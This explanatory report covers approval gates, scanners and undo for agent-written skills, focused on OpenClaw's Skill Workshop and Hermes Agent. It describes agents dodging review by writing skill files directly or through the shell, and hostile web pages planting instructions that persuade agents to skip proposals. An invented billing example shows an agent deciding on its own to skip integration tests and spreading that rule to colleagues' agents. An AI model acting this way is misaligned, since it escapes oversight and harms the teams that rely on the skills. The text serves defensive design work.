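# Approval gates and staged promotion of agent-written skills into shared use

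## What an agent-written skill is and what a gate can control

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent loads when a task calls for them. An AI agent here is a language model that can use tools, for example to read files, run commands, send messages or change records. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which describes the skill service run by the company Zep, reports that a person still writes each skill in most deployments. But agents also write skills. After completing a task, an agent records the procedure that worked, and it or another agent follows that record on similar tasks. A gate is a check that an agent-written skill must pass before it becomes active, reaches more people or gains more permissions.

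### The file and how agents load it

The only required part of a skill is a text file named SKILL.md. It opens with a short block of settings, which must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The instructions follow in free-form text. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, recommends including steps, sample inputs and outputs, and common edge cases, but as of October 2026 it sets no rules for the instructions. The skill's folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents and templates.

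Agents load this material in stages. At the start of a session, the agent receives the name and description of every installed skill, which take up roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only as it needs them. An agent can therefore have dozens of skills installed without filling its context, the text a model can consider at one time.

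Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF files. Claude, the company's model, reads SKILL.md, which points to a second file about forms, and opens that file only if it has a form to fill in. The folder also contains a Python script that extracts a form's fields, and Claude can run the script without reading it. Running it unread saves context but complicates review, because somebody who checks only SKILL.md has not seen the code that will run, and the agent may not have seen it either.

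A skill's description is short, but it strongly affects whether the skill gets used. In most products the model itself decides which skill to load, according to Agent Skills' guide for makers of agents, *How to add skills support to your agent*, and it has little beyond the names and descriptions to go on when it chooses.

Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format on 16 October 2025 and published it as an open standard on 18 December 2025. On 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced Agent Skills as one of four new projects, with Anthropic among the contributors. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had set up the foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI 智能体的“说明书”转为社区共治* (2026), the contribution consisted of the specification, the name and logo, the GitHub organization and the web domain. By then, more than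 70 agent platforms could load skills, and Anthropic put the number of public skills at about a million.

The standard covers packaging and loading. It does not define how to verify, version or govern a skill, as Chalef and colleagues point out, and it has no field for recording approval. A product could record an approval in the optional metadata field, which accepts any extra entries, but other products need not understand the entry, and an agent that writes the file could also write the approval. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, used the metadata field as his example when he called the specification "quite heavily under-specified". Each product therefore decides how to gate skills, and the gates differ a great deal.

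### Why a bad skill does more harm than a bad answer

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's coding agent spends an afternoon releasing a new version of the billing service. Two attempts fail because background jobs keep writing to the database while the agent is changing its structure. The integration tests, which check that the service still works with the systems around it, time out because the test server happens to be down. On the third attempt the agent pauses the jobs, skips the tests, and the release goes through. It then saves this file:

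```
---
name: deploy-billing
description: Deploys a service to production. Use for any release.
---
1. Pause the job queue.
2. Run the database migration.
3. Skip the integration tests; they time out.
4. Restart the workers, then run scripts/check.sh.
```

If the agent had only suggested skipping the tests, the damage would have been limited to one release, and the person at the keyboard could have objected. As step 3 of a skill, the suggestion also applies to later releases, even though the test server is running again and nobody has decided to give up testing. If the team shares the skill, colleagues' agents skip the tests too. Those colleagues were not there that afternoon and cannot tell whether step 3 is a lesson from experience or an accident.

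The way agents handle skills makes this worse. Chalef and colleagues observe that an agent treats a procedure it retrieves as instructions, and the agent often has tools that change data, send messages or move money. The instructions also outlast most other text in a long session. The Agent Skills guide recommends exempting skill content when an agent trims old messages to make room, because an agent that loses its instructions halfway performs worse without any visible error. This is sensible when the skill is good, but it preserves bad skills just as effectively.

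Pausing the jobs was probably the only step that helped in the third attempt, but its success looks like evidence for the whole file. One success isn't enough to tell which steps helped, which may be part of why experiments have often found no benefit from unreviewed agent-written skills.

### From private trial to organization-wide use

A full path from one agent's notes to use by a whole organization includes these states. Few products have all of them, and many go straight from the first to private or team use.

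1. Candidate: the files exist, but agents cannot yet find or follow them.
2. Quarantine: the product stores the files and blocks loading, because a check is pending or has failed.
3. Private use: the skill is active for the agent that wrote it, or for one user.
4. Probation: the skill is active at a lower level of trust while evidence from its use builds up.
5. Team use: agents working for a group, or on a shared project, can load the skill.
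6. Organization-wide use: an administrator provisions the skill, so that it appears in members' accounts without any action of theirs.

Probation can apply to a private skill or to one that a team already shares. Editing an active skill also creates a new candidate. A well-designed product keeps the earlier version in use until the new one passes, because the edit may have come from a single run and other people depend on the file.

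Admission is the step from candidate to active. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers and draws from them ten recurring design patterns, which it arranges into a reference architecture, a general plan against which engineers can compare real systems. One pattern, the "Skill Eligibility Gate", admits a skill to the agent's pool of choices only when stated conditions hold, such as a passed validation, a trusted source or a switch that the user has turned on. The gate comes before the agent sees the skill's description, because the description can influence the agent's choice before any instructions load. In the billing example, the agent sees the words "Use for any release" in every session, so a check that ran only when the agent opened the full file would come too late to prevent that influence.

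The Agent Skills guide recommends the same arrangement for a more practical reason. It advises makers to leave a disabled or forbidden skill off the list so that the model does not waste turns trying to load it.

Xia and colleagues describe the same step in finer terms. A skill is "available" when the system can inspect it, "selectable" when the agent can choose it, and "active" only once its instructions have entered a particular run. Admission in the ordinary product sense makes a skill selectable. Their examples of this gate are mostly modest: on-off switches in Cline and OpenAI Codex, trust in a project folder in Hermes, and filters at loading time in OpenClaw. A switch lets someone exclude a skill but does not assess its quality.

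### Admission, audience and permission

Approving a skill involves three separate decisions: whether the file becomes active (admission), who receives it (audience), and what an agent may do while following it (permission). A team could reasonably admit the deployment checklist, limit it to the two engineers who run billing, and still require a person's consent before an agent runs each billing migration.

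Products often make two of these decisions with one action, most commonly saving a file. The Agent Skills guide tells product makers to search certain folders at the start of each session, including a common folder that different companies' agents read. An agent that saves its own skill in that folder has therefore admitted it to every product that searches there and has no other gate. If the folder is inside a shared code repository, colleagues receive the skill along with the code, so a routine code update promotes it to the team. The guide suggests loading project skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted. This protects against a stranger's repository but does little about a new skill in a repository the user already trusts.

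In December 2025, Anthropic's *Skills per organizzazioni, partner, l'ecosistema* announced that administrators on Team and Enterprise plans could provision skills centrally. These skills were on by default for all users, who could switch individual ones off. An administrator's decision therefore both admitted a skill and set its audience to all users, without asking them for consent first.

A skill file can include a request for permissions. The format has an experimental "allowed-tools" setting, which lists tools the skill may use with advance approval, though support varies between products. Xia and colleagues describe an image-conversion skill in GitHub Copilot CLI that can pre-approve the shell, the general command line, to run one conversion script. That approval covers far more than the script. A comparable Claude Code skill for saving code changes has narrower permissions. It pre-approves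 three git commands for a single turn, although its instructions can stay in context afterwards. Claude Code can also run commands while preparing a skill's text, before the model has seen any of it, so even loading a skill may involve an action that needs permission.

Their remedy is to treat whatever a skill declares as a request, which the host product checks against its own rules each time the agent acts. This means maintaining a second set of rules alongside the skills, and those rules need to cover every route to the same action. When Xia and colleagues applied their architecture to Deep Agents, an open-source agent framework from LangChain, they found that the rules for the file tools did not cover shell commands.

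The code editor Zed separates the decisions to save and use a skill more fully. According to its undated documentation, opening a link to a shared skill writes nothing to disk until the user saves it, and Zed prompts the user to allow or deny the agent's later calls to that skill. Zed does not prompt for its built-in skills, and users can choose to always allow other skills they trust. They will presumably do so for any skill they use daily, which removes the prompt as a check on that skill.

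### The defects a gate might catch

The deployment checklist can illustrate every kind of defect relevant here. These defects differ in what a reviewer or a program must examine to find them.

| Defect | Example | What a check has to examine |
| - | - | - |
| Malicious content | scripts/check.sh sends the server's passwords to an outside address | All files, including scripts and whatever they download |
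| Wrong or unsafe procedure | Step 3 drops the tests from every release | The results of following the skill, or the judgement of someone who knows the service |
| Activation on the wrong tasks | "Use for any release" draws in website releases and takes them from the web team's own skill | The description, next to likely tasks and other skills' descriptions |
| Private data | The script contains a customer's name and account number from the original job | The files, compared with the records of that job |
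| Duplication | Another agent saves "release-billing" with nearly the same steps, and later fixes reach only one of the two | The rest of the library |
| Out-of-date instructions | The company replaces its job queue, and step 1 pauses a queue that nothing uses any more | The current systems, again and again after admission |

Researchers have found deliberately harmful skills in public registries, but an agent can also write a harmful skill unintentionally. The web pages, tool results and messages it handled may contain instructions that an attacker planted, and Chalef and colleagues list the survival of such text into the finished skill as a threat. They also list the flow of evidence from one organization into a skill that another can read. The harm from including private data therefore depends partly on who can read the skill. An account number may be untidy in a private skill, but it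 is a leak in one shared between companies.

Wrong activation is caused by either the wording of a skill's description or a clash of names. Anthropic warns in *Improving skill-creator*, a post about its tool for drafting and testing skills, that as a library grows, broad descriptions cause false triggers and narrow ones never fire. Agent Skills recommends testing with near-misses, which are requests that share keywords with the skill but call for something else. A request to release the company website would be a good near-miss for the billing skill. Names clash when a project's skill has the same name as a user's personal skill. The project's skill usually overrides the personal one, so a new skill can displace an established one even if they share only a name.

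### Blocking and informing, by program or by person

A gate blocks a skill until it passes, while a mark, such as a warning or a "verified" label, adds information but lets the skill through. The Agent Skills guide recommends both for faulty files. A product should skip a skill that has no description, but if a skill's name doesn't match its folder, the product should warn and load it anyway. If two skills have the same name, the product should only log a warning. A label on a web page may well change what a person browsing a library chooses, but it has no effect on an agent picking from a list of names and descriptions unless the software passes the label on or filters by it.

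Programs can check every version of every skill with little effort, but only for what their rules cover. The format's own validator, for example, tests the settings block and naming conventions, so the billing skill would pass despite all its defects. Human reviewers can catch more. Anthropic advises anyone installing a skill from a less trusted source to read all its files, paying particular attention to code dependencies, bundled resources and instructions to contact outside addresses. An engineer who knows the billing service would question step 3 immediately. An administrator who approves skills for forty departments might not, and would take longer. More generally, Xia and colleagues say that weak validation lets errors spread, while strict validation delays useful updates.

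A single inspection at admission, whoever does it, cannot catch a skill that will fail when the company later replaces a queue, and it rarely shows whether a procedure works on tasks other than the first. Finding those defects requires evidence from later use, which existing products seem weakest at gathering and using. Xia and colleagues compared eight agent systems with their own architecture and found the functions for supplying, selecting and controlling skills in 47 of 48 cases, though 11 of those depended on a particular channel or on settings such as an approval check that someone has to configure. For the functions that record what happened in a run, verify it and feed it back into revisions, 14 of 24 ratings were partial or found nothing established. The exact counts deserve some caution because one author made the ratings, largely from the makers' own documentation, and all eight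 systems had helped to shape the architecture.

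## OpenClaw's Skill Workshop: a review step added, relaxed and replaced by undo

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and use through a web page, a command line or chat services such as Telegram. Its Skill Workshop writes and stores the agent's own skills. In June 2026 the developers added a review step before every change made through the Workshop. From version 2026.8.1, the agent could learn without that review on new installations, and by late November each change took effect at once and users could undo it.

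| As of | What the agent learns in the background | When the agent itself applies a proposal |
| - | - | - |
| 25 May 2026, optional plugin | Nothing until a user turns the plugin on; then it waits as a proposal | A person must approve |
| 24 June 2026 | Nothing; if the user turns learning on, it waits as a proposal | A person must approve |
| 15 July 2026 | Nothing; if the user turns learning on, it waits as a proposal | No approval prompt |
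| Version 2026.8.1 | Takes effect without review on new installations | No approval prompt |
| Version 2026.10.4 | The agent edits its skill files directly | No approval prompt |
| Version 2026.10.10-beta.1, 15 October 2026 | Takes effect at once; the earlier version is kept | Proposals no longer exist |
| 28 November 2026 | Takes effect at once, after a scan; the earlier version is kept | Proposals no longer exist; background drafts are optional |

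OpenClaw used the title *Skill Workshop* for both its launch post and successive editions of a manual page, so readers can distinguish them only by date.

### Review before every change

Skill Workshop began as an experimental plugin. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop plugin*, a short page in the package for version 2026.5.7, already lists "pending review" among its features. In a longer manual page as of 25 May, OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin*, the developers recommended that anyone who turned the plugin on start by approving each skill. Proposed skills came from three sources: the agent could suggest one itself, the plugin picked up phrases such as "next time" and "from now on", and a separate model run read recent conversation for procedures worth keeping. The model in that run had no tools and could return at most one proposal.

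A user could also let the plugin automatically apply proposals that passed its security scan. The developers advised against this where a broad team shared the skills, where the workspace held sensitive procedures, or where the agent often read hostile web pages and email. This setting was for trusted personal setups whose owner had already reviewed what the agent tended to propose.

On 31 May, in the notes for version 2026.5.31-beta.1, OpenClaw (2026) announced a new Skill Workshop with pending proposals and data for reversing a change. The launch post of 3 June, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, explained that skills needed review because a bad skill, unlike a single bad answer, affects later work. The developers also expected drafts to be "often almost right", with a step missing or a fallback that was not safe enough. The interface therefore showed proposals one at a time with three buttons,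 "Use it", "Tweak it" and "Skip". "Tweak it" sent the draft back to the agent with the user's corrections.

### How a proposal became a skill

The manual page as of 24 June, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, sets out the procedure:

1. The agent calls a tool named skill_workshop, which saves the draft as PROPOSAL.md. Agents load skills from SKILL.md, so they cannot yet follow the draft. Any scripts, templates or reference files wait alongside it.
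2. If the draft would change an existing skill, OpenClaw records a hash of the live version. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any edit to the file produces a different code.
3. The user reads the draft and can ask for revisions, reject it, quarantine it or apply it. A revised draft is still pending.
4. When someone applies the draft, OpenClaw runs its security scanner again, saves what it would need to reverse the change, and only then writes SKILL.md.

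A proposal was "pending" until one of those decisions made it "applied", "rejected" or "quarantined". It became "stale" if the live skill changed first. OpenClaw accepted decisions only on pending proposals.

The hash protected edits made to a skill while a proposal was waiting for approval. Suppose an agent proposes a version of the billing skill that restores the integration tests. Before anybody approves it, a colleague edits step 1 because the company has replaced its job queue. Overwriting the file with the approved proposal would restore the tests but also return step 1 to the old queue. The hash lets OpenClaw detect that the live skill has changed, so it marks the proposal stale and does not apply it. Somebody then has to redraft the test correction from the current file, but this takes little work and keeps both edits.

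A related problem is that a draft can change after a person reads it but before they approve it. The release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1* (2026) describe tying each decision to the exact revision the user reviewed, so an agent that revised a draft in that interval had to submit the new text for another review.

The scanner looked for text patterns. In the May plugin, five kinds of finding counted as critical and sent a proposal to quarantine. These included instructions to ignore earlier instructions, encouragement to bypass tool approval, and code that appeared to send environment data (settings that often include passwords) over the network. Broad deletion commands only drew a warning. The rule for applying proposals was essentially the same by 10 September, when critical findings blocked a proposal and warnings did not, according to OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works*. The scanner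 could have caught the billing skill's scripts/check.sh if the script sent the server's environment to an outside address. None of the May rules concerned skipped tests, so catching step 3 depended on a person reading the draft. Public skill registries offer evidence on how often such scanners are right.

OpenClaw's *Proposal content, support files, and the agent tool*, as of 10 September, describes a way to add better tests through plugins called evaluators. An evaluator received the exact draft and, for an update, the complete current skill. It could measure the draft and return "pass", "revise" or "block". A company could have used one to run the billing skill against a test server. But somebody had to start each evaluation, and only a completed "block" stopped a proposal, so a draft could still proceed if its evaluator crashed.

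The queue held at most 50 proposals, pending and quarantined combined. In the May plugin, OpenClaw kept only the newest proposals when the queue exceeded that limit, so an owner who ignored it long enough would lose the oldest ones unread.

An agent with ordinary file access could also bypass the proposal system by saving a SKILL.md file directly. The developers told agents to write skills only through skill_workshop, but as of 10 September OpenClaw described this rule as "advisory and prompt-enforced" and said a hard guard was not then possible. The system therefore depended on agents following their instructions, and a hostile web page that persuaded an agent to ignore them could also have persuaded it to skip the proposal.

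### From approval prompts to automatic learning

In June, OpenClaw prompted the user for permission when an agent tried to apply a proposal. By 15 July the prompt was off by default, according to that day's version of the manual page *Skill Workshop*. The v2026.8.1 notes list the change, pull request #107690, as removing "redundant" prompts, without further explanation. "Redundant" fits the manual's example, in which a user types "Apply the morning-catchup proposal" and would then have had to confirm the same decision. But the new default also removed the prompt for cases where an agent applies a draft that nobody has mentioned, and the word fits those less well.

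The prompt was also a limited check, because it showed only a summary of the proposal. As OpenClaw described it in July, the prompt listed the proposal's number, the target skill, the description, the number of supporting files and the length of the text. Someone reviewing the billing skill in the prompt would have seen "Deploys a service to production" but would have had to open the draft to find step 3. If nobody answered before the prompt expired, the proposal stayed pending.

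At this point, proposals from background learning still required review. OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, as of 15 July, stated that the feature was off by default and that each procedure it found stayed pending until an operator applied it. The background reviewer could draft one proposal but could not apply it, whatever the approval setting.

Version 2026.8.1 reversed that default in pull request #115576. New installations started in "auto" mode, in which the agent could create and change its own skills without asking, while existing users kept their current setting. Skills written by people remained off limits to automatic edits. The automatic default is therefore older than version 2026.10.4, though it is sometimes dated to that version.

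By September the agent's background edits no longer passed through the proposal system. OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, as of 20 September, describes a reviewing run that changed skill files with ordinary file and shell tools. No scanner checked the edits after the run, and OpenClaw took no snapshot to restore from. The developers told users to rely on their own backups. OpenClaw's documentation of 9 September notes that if a review failed halfway, the edits it had already completed remained in place.

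When the agent repaired a skill during a conversation, OpenClaw still scanned the repair, checked the hash and saved data for reversing it. Edits made in the background, with nobody watching, therefore had fewer protections than these repairs.

The developers gave their fullest set of reasons in the September page's section "Why auto is safe to default". The reviewing run's file tools could reach only the folder of learned skills. The run had no more permissions than the conversation it reviewed, and shell commands still needed whatever approval the operator had set. The review did not delay the user's work, and it lost its authority if the original conversation disappeared. The agent also read the relevant files in full and checked its own changes.

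Most of these reasons concern what the reviewing run could affect while editing. They barely address what the agent would later do with the edited skill, which was the danger described in the launch post. Only the last concerns the quality of the procedure, and it relies on the judgement of the agent that wrote the procedure. The developers acknowledged that an agent could still make a wrong edit and pointed users who wanted to review everything to the "propose" mode.

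That mode required human approval only if a second setting was also on. *Skill Workshop*, a page on the unofficial site Clawdocs that describes version 2026.10.4, advised setting the mode to "propose" and turning the approval prompt back on. With only the mode set, background lessons arrived as drafts, but the agent could apply them itself. The page also reported that direct edits in this version still had no rollback snapshots, and it suggested checking the skill list occasionally, especially for agents that handle email, money or a command line.

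### Saved versions in place of proposals

OpenClaw published version 2026.10.10-beta.1 on 15 October. According to Clawdocs, it retired proposals, the approval setting and the "propose" mode. Skill changes now took effect immediately, and users could restore the previous version. The upgrade turned "propose" into "off", so owners who had asked to review every lesson got no background learning and weren't told. This was at least the cautious way to convert the setting. The upgrade archived waiting drafts without installing them.

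Clawdocs cites pull requests #161057 and #168577 for these changes but gives no reason. OpenClaw's own upgrade instructions say only that earlier releases staged learned skills as proposals for review. The removal of the review step is therefore not evidence that review had failed or that users had stopped reading proposals. OpenClaw's pages on Skill Workshop don't report how many proposals people rejected, how many harmful ones they let through, or how often they have used undo since.

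By 28 November, OpenClaw's manual page *Skill Workshop* described a complete replacement for the review step. All changes to learned skills go through the skill_workshop tool, which checks the name, description and size and runs the security scanner before it writes anything. A critical finding, such as a password in the text, stops the write, and the agent receives a report of the rule broken and the file and line where it happened. Before each change, OpenClaw copies the whole skill. It keeps the ten newest copies and a log of who changed what and why.

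Unlike in June, skills now went live without human review. But this restored two protections that version 2026.10.4 lacked, since background edits were again scanned and could be rolled back. Users who upgraded from the October release with the default settings had more control over the agent's learning than before.

The background review is also narrower than it was in September. According to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, as of 27 November, it starts once a conversation has reached ten model iterations (rounds in which the model reads, acts or answers) and the agent has been idle for 30 seconds. The reviewing run gets a copy of the conversation and can use only skill_workshop. It must read a skill before changing it, makes at most one change, and is supposed to act only on a correction, a method that worked after trial and error, or a faulty step in an existing skill. OpenClaw expects most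 reviews to change nothing.

In the billing example, "pause the job queue first" is the kind of lesson this review should keep. The review should leave out environment failures, such as a test server that is down, so it should drop step 3. That depends on the model recognizing that the timeouts were temporary.

### What undo can repair

When a background review changes a skill, a line marked "Learned" appears in the web interface with an Undo button. Undo restores every skill the review changed to its state before the review and archives any skill the review created. Users can also type "undo" in the conversation or restore one skill from its history. Restoring saves the current copy first, so a mistaken undo can be reversed.

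Undo helps only if someone notices the change. Notices in chat channels are off by default, and Slack never receives them, so a person who talks to the agent only through Slack would have to open the web interface to learn that a skill had changed. A user who notices later, after the skill produces bad results, can still undo the change, but only ten earlier copies are saved, so the version from before the mistake is lost after more than ten further changes to the same skill.

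Undo also restores only the skill file and doesn't reverse what the agent did while using it. If the agent learned on Monday to skip the integration tests and its owner noticed on Friday, one click would restore the skill, but that week's releases would already have gone out without those tests. The harm may be small for an agent that sorts a personal inbox, but if an agent sends payments or changes a production database, restoring a saved version can't reverse some of the harm. The May advice against automatic writing covered similar cases, namely sensitive procedures and hostile input, and both can still arise under the November defaults.

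A weakness of approval beforehand is that the reviewer judges a skill without having seen it used. An owner who watches the next two releases may notice that tests are missing, even if the draft looked reasonable. Undo lets the owner act on that experience without having read every draft in advance. If a learned skill turns out to be wrong, the agent is also supposed to correct the faulty step in the same turn. Approval and undo suit different mistakes, and a cautious owner of a billing agent might want both.

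OpenClaw also archives a learned skill after 30 days without activity, and an operator with administrator rights can restore it at any time. In July, OpenClaw marked a skill stale after 30 days and archived it after 90. By September, the weekly review, in which a model reorganized the collection, had replaced these time limits. By November, OpenClaw had dropped that review and returned to a time limit.

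Disuse is a rough sign of a bad skill. A correct procedure for closing the yearly accounts would be archived eleven months before its next use. The billing skill, which is described as suitable for any release, would stay active because the 30 days would start again each time an agent opened it for the wrong task. Cleanup does not run for agents that use OpenAI's Codex software, because OpenClaw cannot detect which skills they have read.

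The most demanding check in the November version applies when OpenClaw shortens a skill. Once a day, OpenClaw picks one learned skill whose main text exceeds 12 KB and has a model move rarely needed sections into separate files. A second model call then compares the old and new texts rule by rule, looking for rules that were lost, weakened or added. If the comparison still finds such changes after one attempt at repair, OpenClaw leaves the skill unchanged. New lessons don't get an independent check like this. After the agent writes one, OpenClaw may return up to three remarks about style or length, and for a new skill it lists the agent's other skills so the agent can check for duplication.

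### Drafts as an option

The "propose" mode was back by late November in a simpler form. When a background review finds a lesson, it now saves a full draft and the reason for it, and agents never load the draft as a skill. The web interface compares a draft for an existing skill with the live text, and the owner can apply or discard the draft. The owner can also ask the agent to read all the waiting drafts, merge those that overlap and suggest which to keep. The agent asks before it saves anything. Drafts that the October upgrade had archived move back to the list of waiting drafts.

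This gate covers less than the earlier one. It holds only what the background review finds, while a skill the user asks for goes live immediately, even in "propose" mode. The /learn command, which tells the agent to save a procedure from the current conversation, created a pending proposal in September, but by November it wrote to the live skills. OpenClaw also removed the hook for evaluators along with the proposals. Plugins can still observe a change, but only after it takes effect, so they can no longer test a skill before it is admitted.

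OpenClaw kept the limit of 50 waiting drafts but now applies it to each agent separately. Once an agent reaches the limit, reviews save nothing new. Because OpenClaw does not announce drafts, an owner who forgets to check the list may not notice that learning has stopped. Hermes, another agent, likewise leaves approval up to the user.

### Who else receives the skill

While OpenClaw relaxed its review of learned skills, it also reduced the number of agents that received each skill automatically. In June, an applied proposal went into the skills folder of a workspace, the project folder where agents work. Since OpenClaw's *v2026.9.3* (2026), each agent keeps its learned skills in its own collection across workspaces. Clawdocs notes that one agent cannot see what another has learned. An unreviewed mistake in the billing skill therefore stays with the agent that made it, unless someone passes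 it on.

Within that one agent, though, as of 28 November OpenClaw exempts learned skills from any list of permitted skills the operator has set. The agent can always see them, and an operator who wants to hide one has to archive it. An agent limited to five approved skills can therefore start using a sixth as soon as it writes one.

Clawdocs tells users to share a learned skill by copying it into the managed folder, a shared location for skills on the same installation. It mentions no scan or sign-off for the copy. The managed version then takes precedence over a learned skill of the same name. If the original agent kept improving its own copy, it would still load the shared one, and the improvements would go unused until somebody copied the file again. Copying is therefore a crude form of pinning, since the shared skill changes only when a person changes it.

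When several people share a Gateway (the central OpenClaw process that runs the agents), each can have a personal library. As of 9 September, OpenClaw's *Personal library authoring* describes a gate based mainly on identity. A skill becomes available after validation and a scan, with no draft stage, but the request must come from a person who is signed in and taking part in the conversation. Background reviews, scheduled jobs and helper agents cannot publish on that person's behalf, so their improvements remain suggestions. If a colleague takes over the conversation while the agent is writing, the agent needs a new message from an identified person before it can publish.

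The owner can then share the skill with the team. The page doesn't describe a second person reviewing it at that step, so a personal skill can reach colleagues after only a scan and its owner's decision. An administrator is needed only if the team is to take over managing the skill, because only an administrator can transfer ownership.

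## Hermes Agent: optional sign-off and shared folders

Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the AI company Nous Research, writes and changes its own skills. As of 24 October 2026, Nous Research's *Skills System* documents a setting that makes every such change wait for approval, but the setting is off by default. Who receives a skill depends on the folder where the agent saves it, so a skill can reach a whole team without anyone having decided to promote it.

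### Approval before every write

The agent manages skills through the skill_manage tool. It is instructed to record non-trivial workflows, which in practice means a multi-step procedure worth repeating, a method that worked after several errors, or a correction from the user. A background review that runs after the agent answers can also save skills. These writes normally take effect immediately.

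Turning on skills.write_approval holds back everything the tool can do: creating, patching, rewriting or deleting a skill, and adding or removing its supporting files. Hermes puts each change in a pending folder on the user's machine, where it survives restarts, and leaves the live skill alone. The user then has these commands:

- `/skills pending` lists the waiting changes, with a one-line summary of each.
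- `/skills diff` shows the exact lines that a change would add or remove.
- `/skills approve` and `/skills reject` apply or drop one change, or all of them together.

Hermes has a similar gate for its memory, the short facts it keeps about the user. In a command-line conversation, it asks for approval of those facts immediately. It never does this for skills, because Nous Research considers a SKILL.md file too long to review inside a prompt. This avoids the weakness of OpenClaw's old approval prompt, which showed only a summary, but a user can still approve all the waiting changes after reading only their one-line summaries. Hermes also shortens diffs in chat apps, so someone reviewing on a phone may need the command line to see the rest.

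Nous Research suggests the approval setting for small models that misjudge what they have learned, for secure environments, and for anyone who wants to watch what the agent is learning. Its documentation includes no figures on how many users turn approval on or how many changes they reject, and there seem to be no published accounts from users. So nobody outside the company can tell whether users read the diffs or soon start approving everything.

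The gate covers writes made through skill_manage, but an agent running directly on a user's machine has the same file access as that user. It could presumably edit a SKILL.md file with a shell command, and the edit would not appear in the queue. OpenClaw's proposals had the same problem.

### The optional scanner

A separate setting, skills.guard_agent_created, scans what the agent writes for text that suggests credential theft, planted instructions or sending data to outsiders. It is easy to confuse with approval, but writes with no findings go through without the user seeing them. When the scan does find something, Hermes prompts the user and gives the scanner's reason. If the user refuses, the agent receives an error explaining why.

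This scanner is also off by default. As of 20 September 2026, Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration* explained that legitimate workflows set it off too often by using the folder for SSH login keys or mentioning the variable that holds an OpenAI key. These false alarms are the only operating experience the company reports with either setting.

Like OpenClaw's scanner, this one might catch a billing script that sends passwords elsewhere but would miss the skipped tests. An engineer who reads the diff would probably object to the missing tests but could easily overlook what a long script does. The two settings work independently, so a cautious user can turn both on.

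Hermes checks agents' shell commands by default. Nous Research's *Secure Hermes on a Work Machine* lists recursive deletions, disk operations and writes to system folders among the patterns that require approval, and in the default mode a second model assesses the risk. This offers some protection against a skill that tells an agent to delete a database, but not against one that tells it to skip tests, because skipping a test involves no command that the check could stop.

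### Changes after a skill is saved

Hermes also has a "curator", a background process that tidies the skills folder. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, as of May 2026, it ran about once a week when the agent was idle, marking skills stale after 30 days without use and archiving them after 90. A model then reviewed the collection and could patch or archive skills and merge those that overlapped. From v0.17.0, released in June, the curator no longer incurred model costs on every routine run, according to the release notes copied in *chore(deps): update dependency nousresearch/hermes-agent to v2026.6.19* (2026).

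The May curator could not distinguish handwritten skills from those the agent had saved. Nous Research therefore delayed the first run by a week and advised users to preview it and pin the skills they relied on. A Hermes pin prevents deletion but allows edits, so it does not keep a skill at a fixed version.

Before each curator run, Hermes copied the whole local skills folder. It kept the five newest copies, and one command restored the latest. This made a bad merge easy to reverse. It helped less with a bad patch from an ordinary conversation, because the next copy already included the patch. The copies also left out shared folders elsewhere on the machine or network, where mistakes affect more people.

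### How a folder setting can replace promotion

Nous Research's *Authoring Hermes-Agent Skills (in-repo)* describes skills that the agent makes with skill_manage as "personal, not shared". That is true of the default folder, which is in the user's home directory. But skills.create_dir can send new skills elsewhere, and Nous Research suggests a shared "brain" directory or a volume that serves a fleet of agents. Hermes then changes the agent's instructions to name the new folder.

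If other people's agents search that folder, every new skill reaches all of them as soon as the agent saves it. Whoever chose the folder made that decision before any of the skills existed. With write approval on, each new skill needs approval from the user whose agent wrote it, and that single approval both admits the skill and promotes it to the team.

A second setting, skills.external_dirs, adds folders for Hermes to search for skills, such as a team's collection. The agent still saves new skills in its usual folder, but it edits existing skills where it finds them, which may be in the team's collection. Nous Research warns that these folders are "not a write-protection boundary" and recommends file permissions, or a separate profile, for any that must stay read-only. The curator leaves external folders alone, so the risk comes from the agent's other edits.

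### One patch under three arrangements

Suppose that a team keeps a sound version of the billing skill in a shared folder, and every engineer has added the folder to external_dirs. One engineer's agent runs a release while the test server is down. It concludes that the tests are the problem and patches the skill:

```
-3. Run the integration tests.
+3. Skip the integration tests; they time out.
```

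With approval off, Hermes changes the shared file immediately. The next colleague whose agent loads the skill will release without tests, having had no chance to refuse the change. Even the first engineer may not know about the change if the patch came from the background review.

If the engineer has turned approval on, the patch waits in the engineer's own pending folder and the team's skill keeps its tests. The diff is two lines long, and anyone who knows that the server was down that day will reject it. If the engineer approves it, it goes to everybody without review by the skill's author or the rest of the team. Each engineer also controls the setting separately, so five could turn it on and the sixth engineer's agent could still rewrite the file without asking. An administrator may be able to prevent this, because Nous Research's *Managed Scope* describes a way to lock chosen settings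 for all users of a machine. If write_approval can be locked this way, every agent's patch will wait for approval from that agent's user, but not from the team.

If the engineer's account has read-only access to the folder, the operating system blocks the write whether approval is on or off. Only someone with permission to edit the folder can then improve the skill, so that person becomes the team's reviewer, and even useful corrections have to wait for them. The reviewer's own agent is still a risk, because it normally runs with the reviewer's permissions and can edit the folder unless approval is on.

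Even with read-only permissions, the engineer can use a different procedure privately. If a skill in the local folder has the same name as one in an external folder, Hermes uses the local skill, hides the shared copy and logs a warning. A local "deploy-billing" without tests would affect only that engineer's releases, but the engineer's agent would also stop receiving the team's corrections.

### Skills in a code repository

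Hermes treats skills that come with a code repository more carefully than those in an external folder. When a user starts it inside a repository that contains skills, it reports how many it found and loads none of them until the user runs `hermes skills trust`. Scheduled jobs use the user's earlier decision and cannot mark a repository as trusted.

Users decide this once for the whole repository, but each update they download can change its skills. Hermes therefore scans each skill before listing it for the agent and stores the result with a hash of the content, so it can rescan the skill after any change. It quarantines any skill that the scanner rates "dangerous", for example because of planted instructions, hidden text or commands that send credentials away. Quarantined skills disappear from the agent's list, and trying to load one by name returns an error with an explanation.

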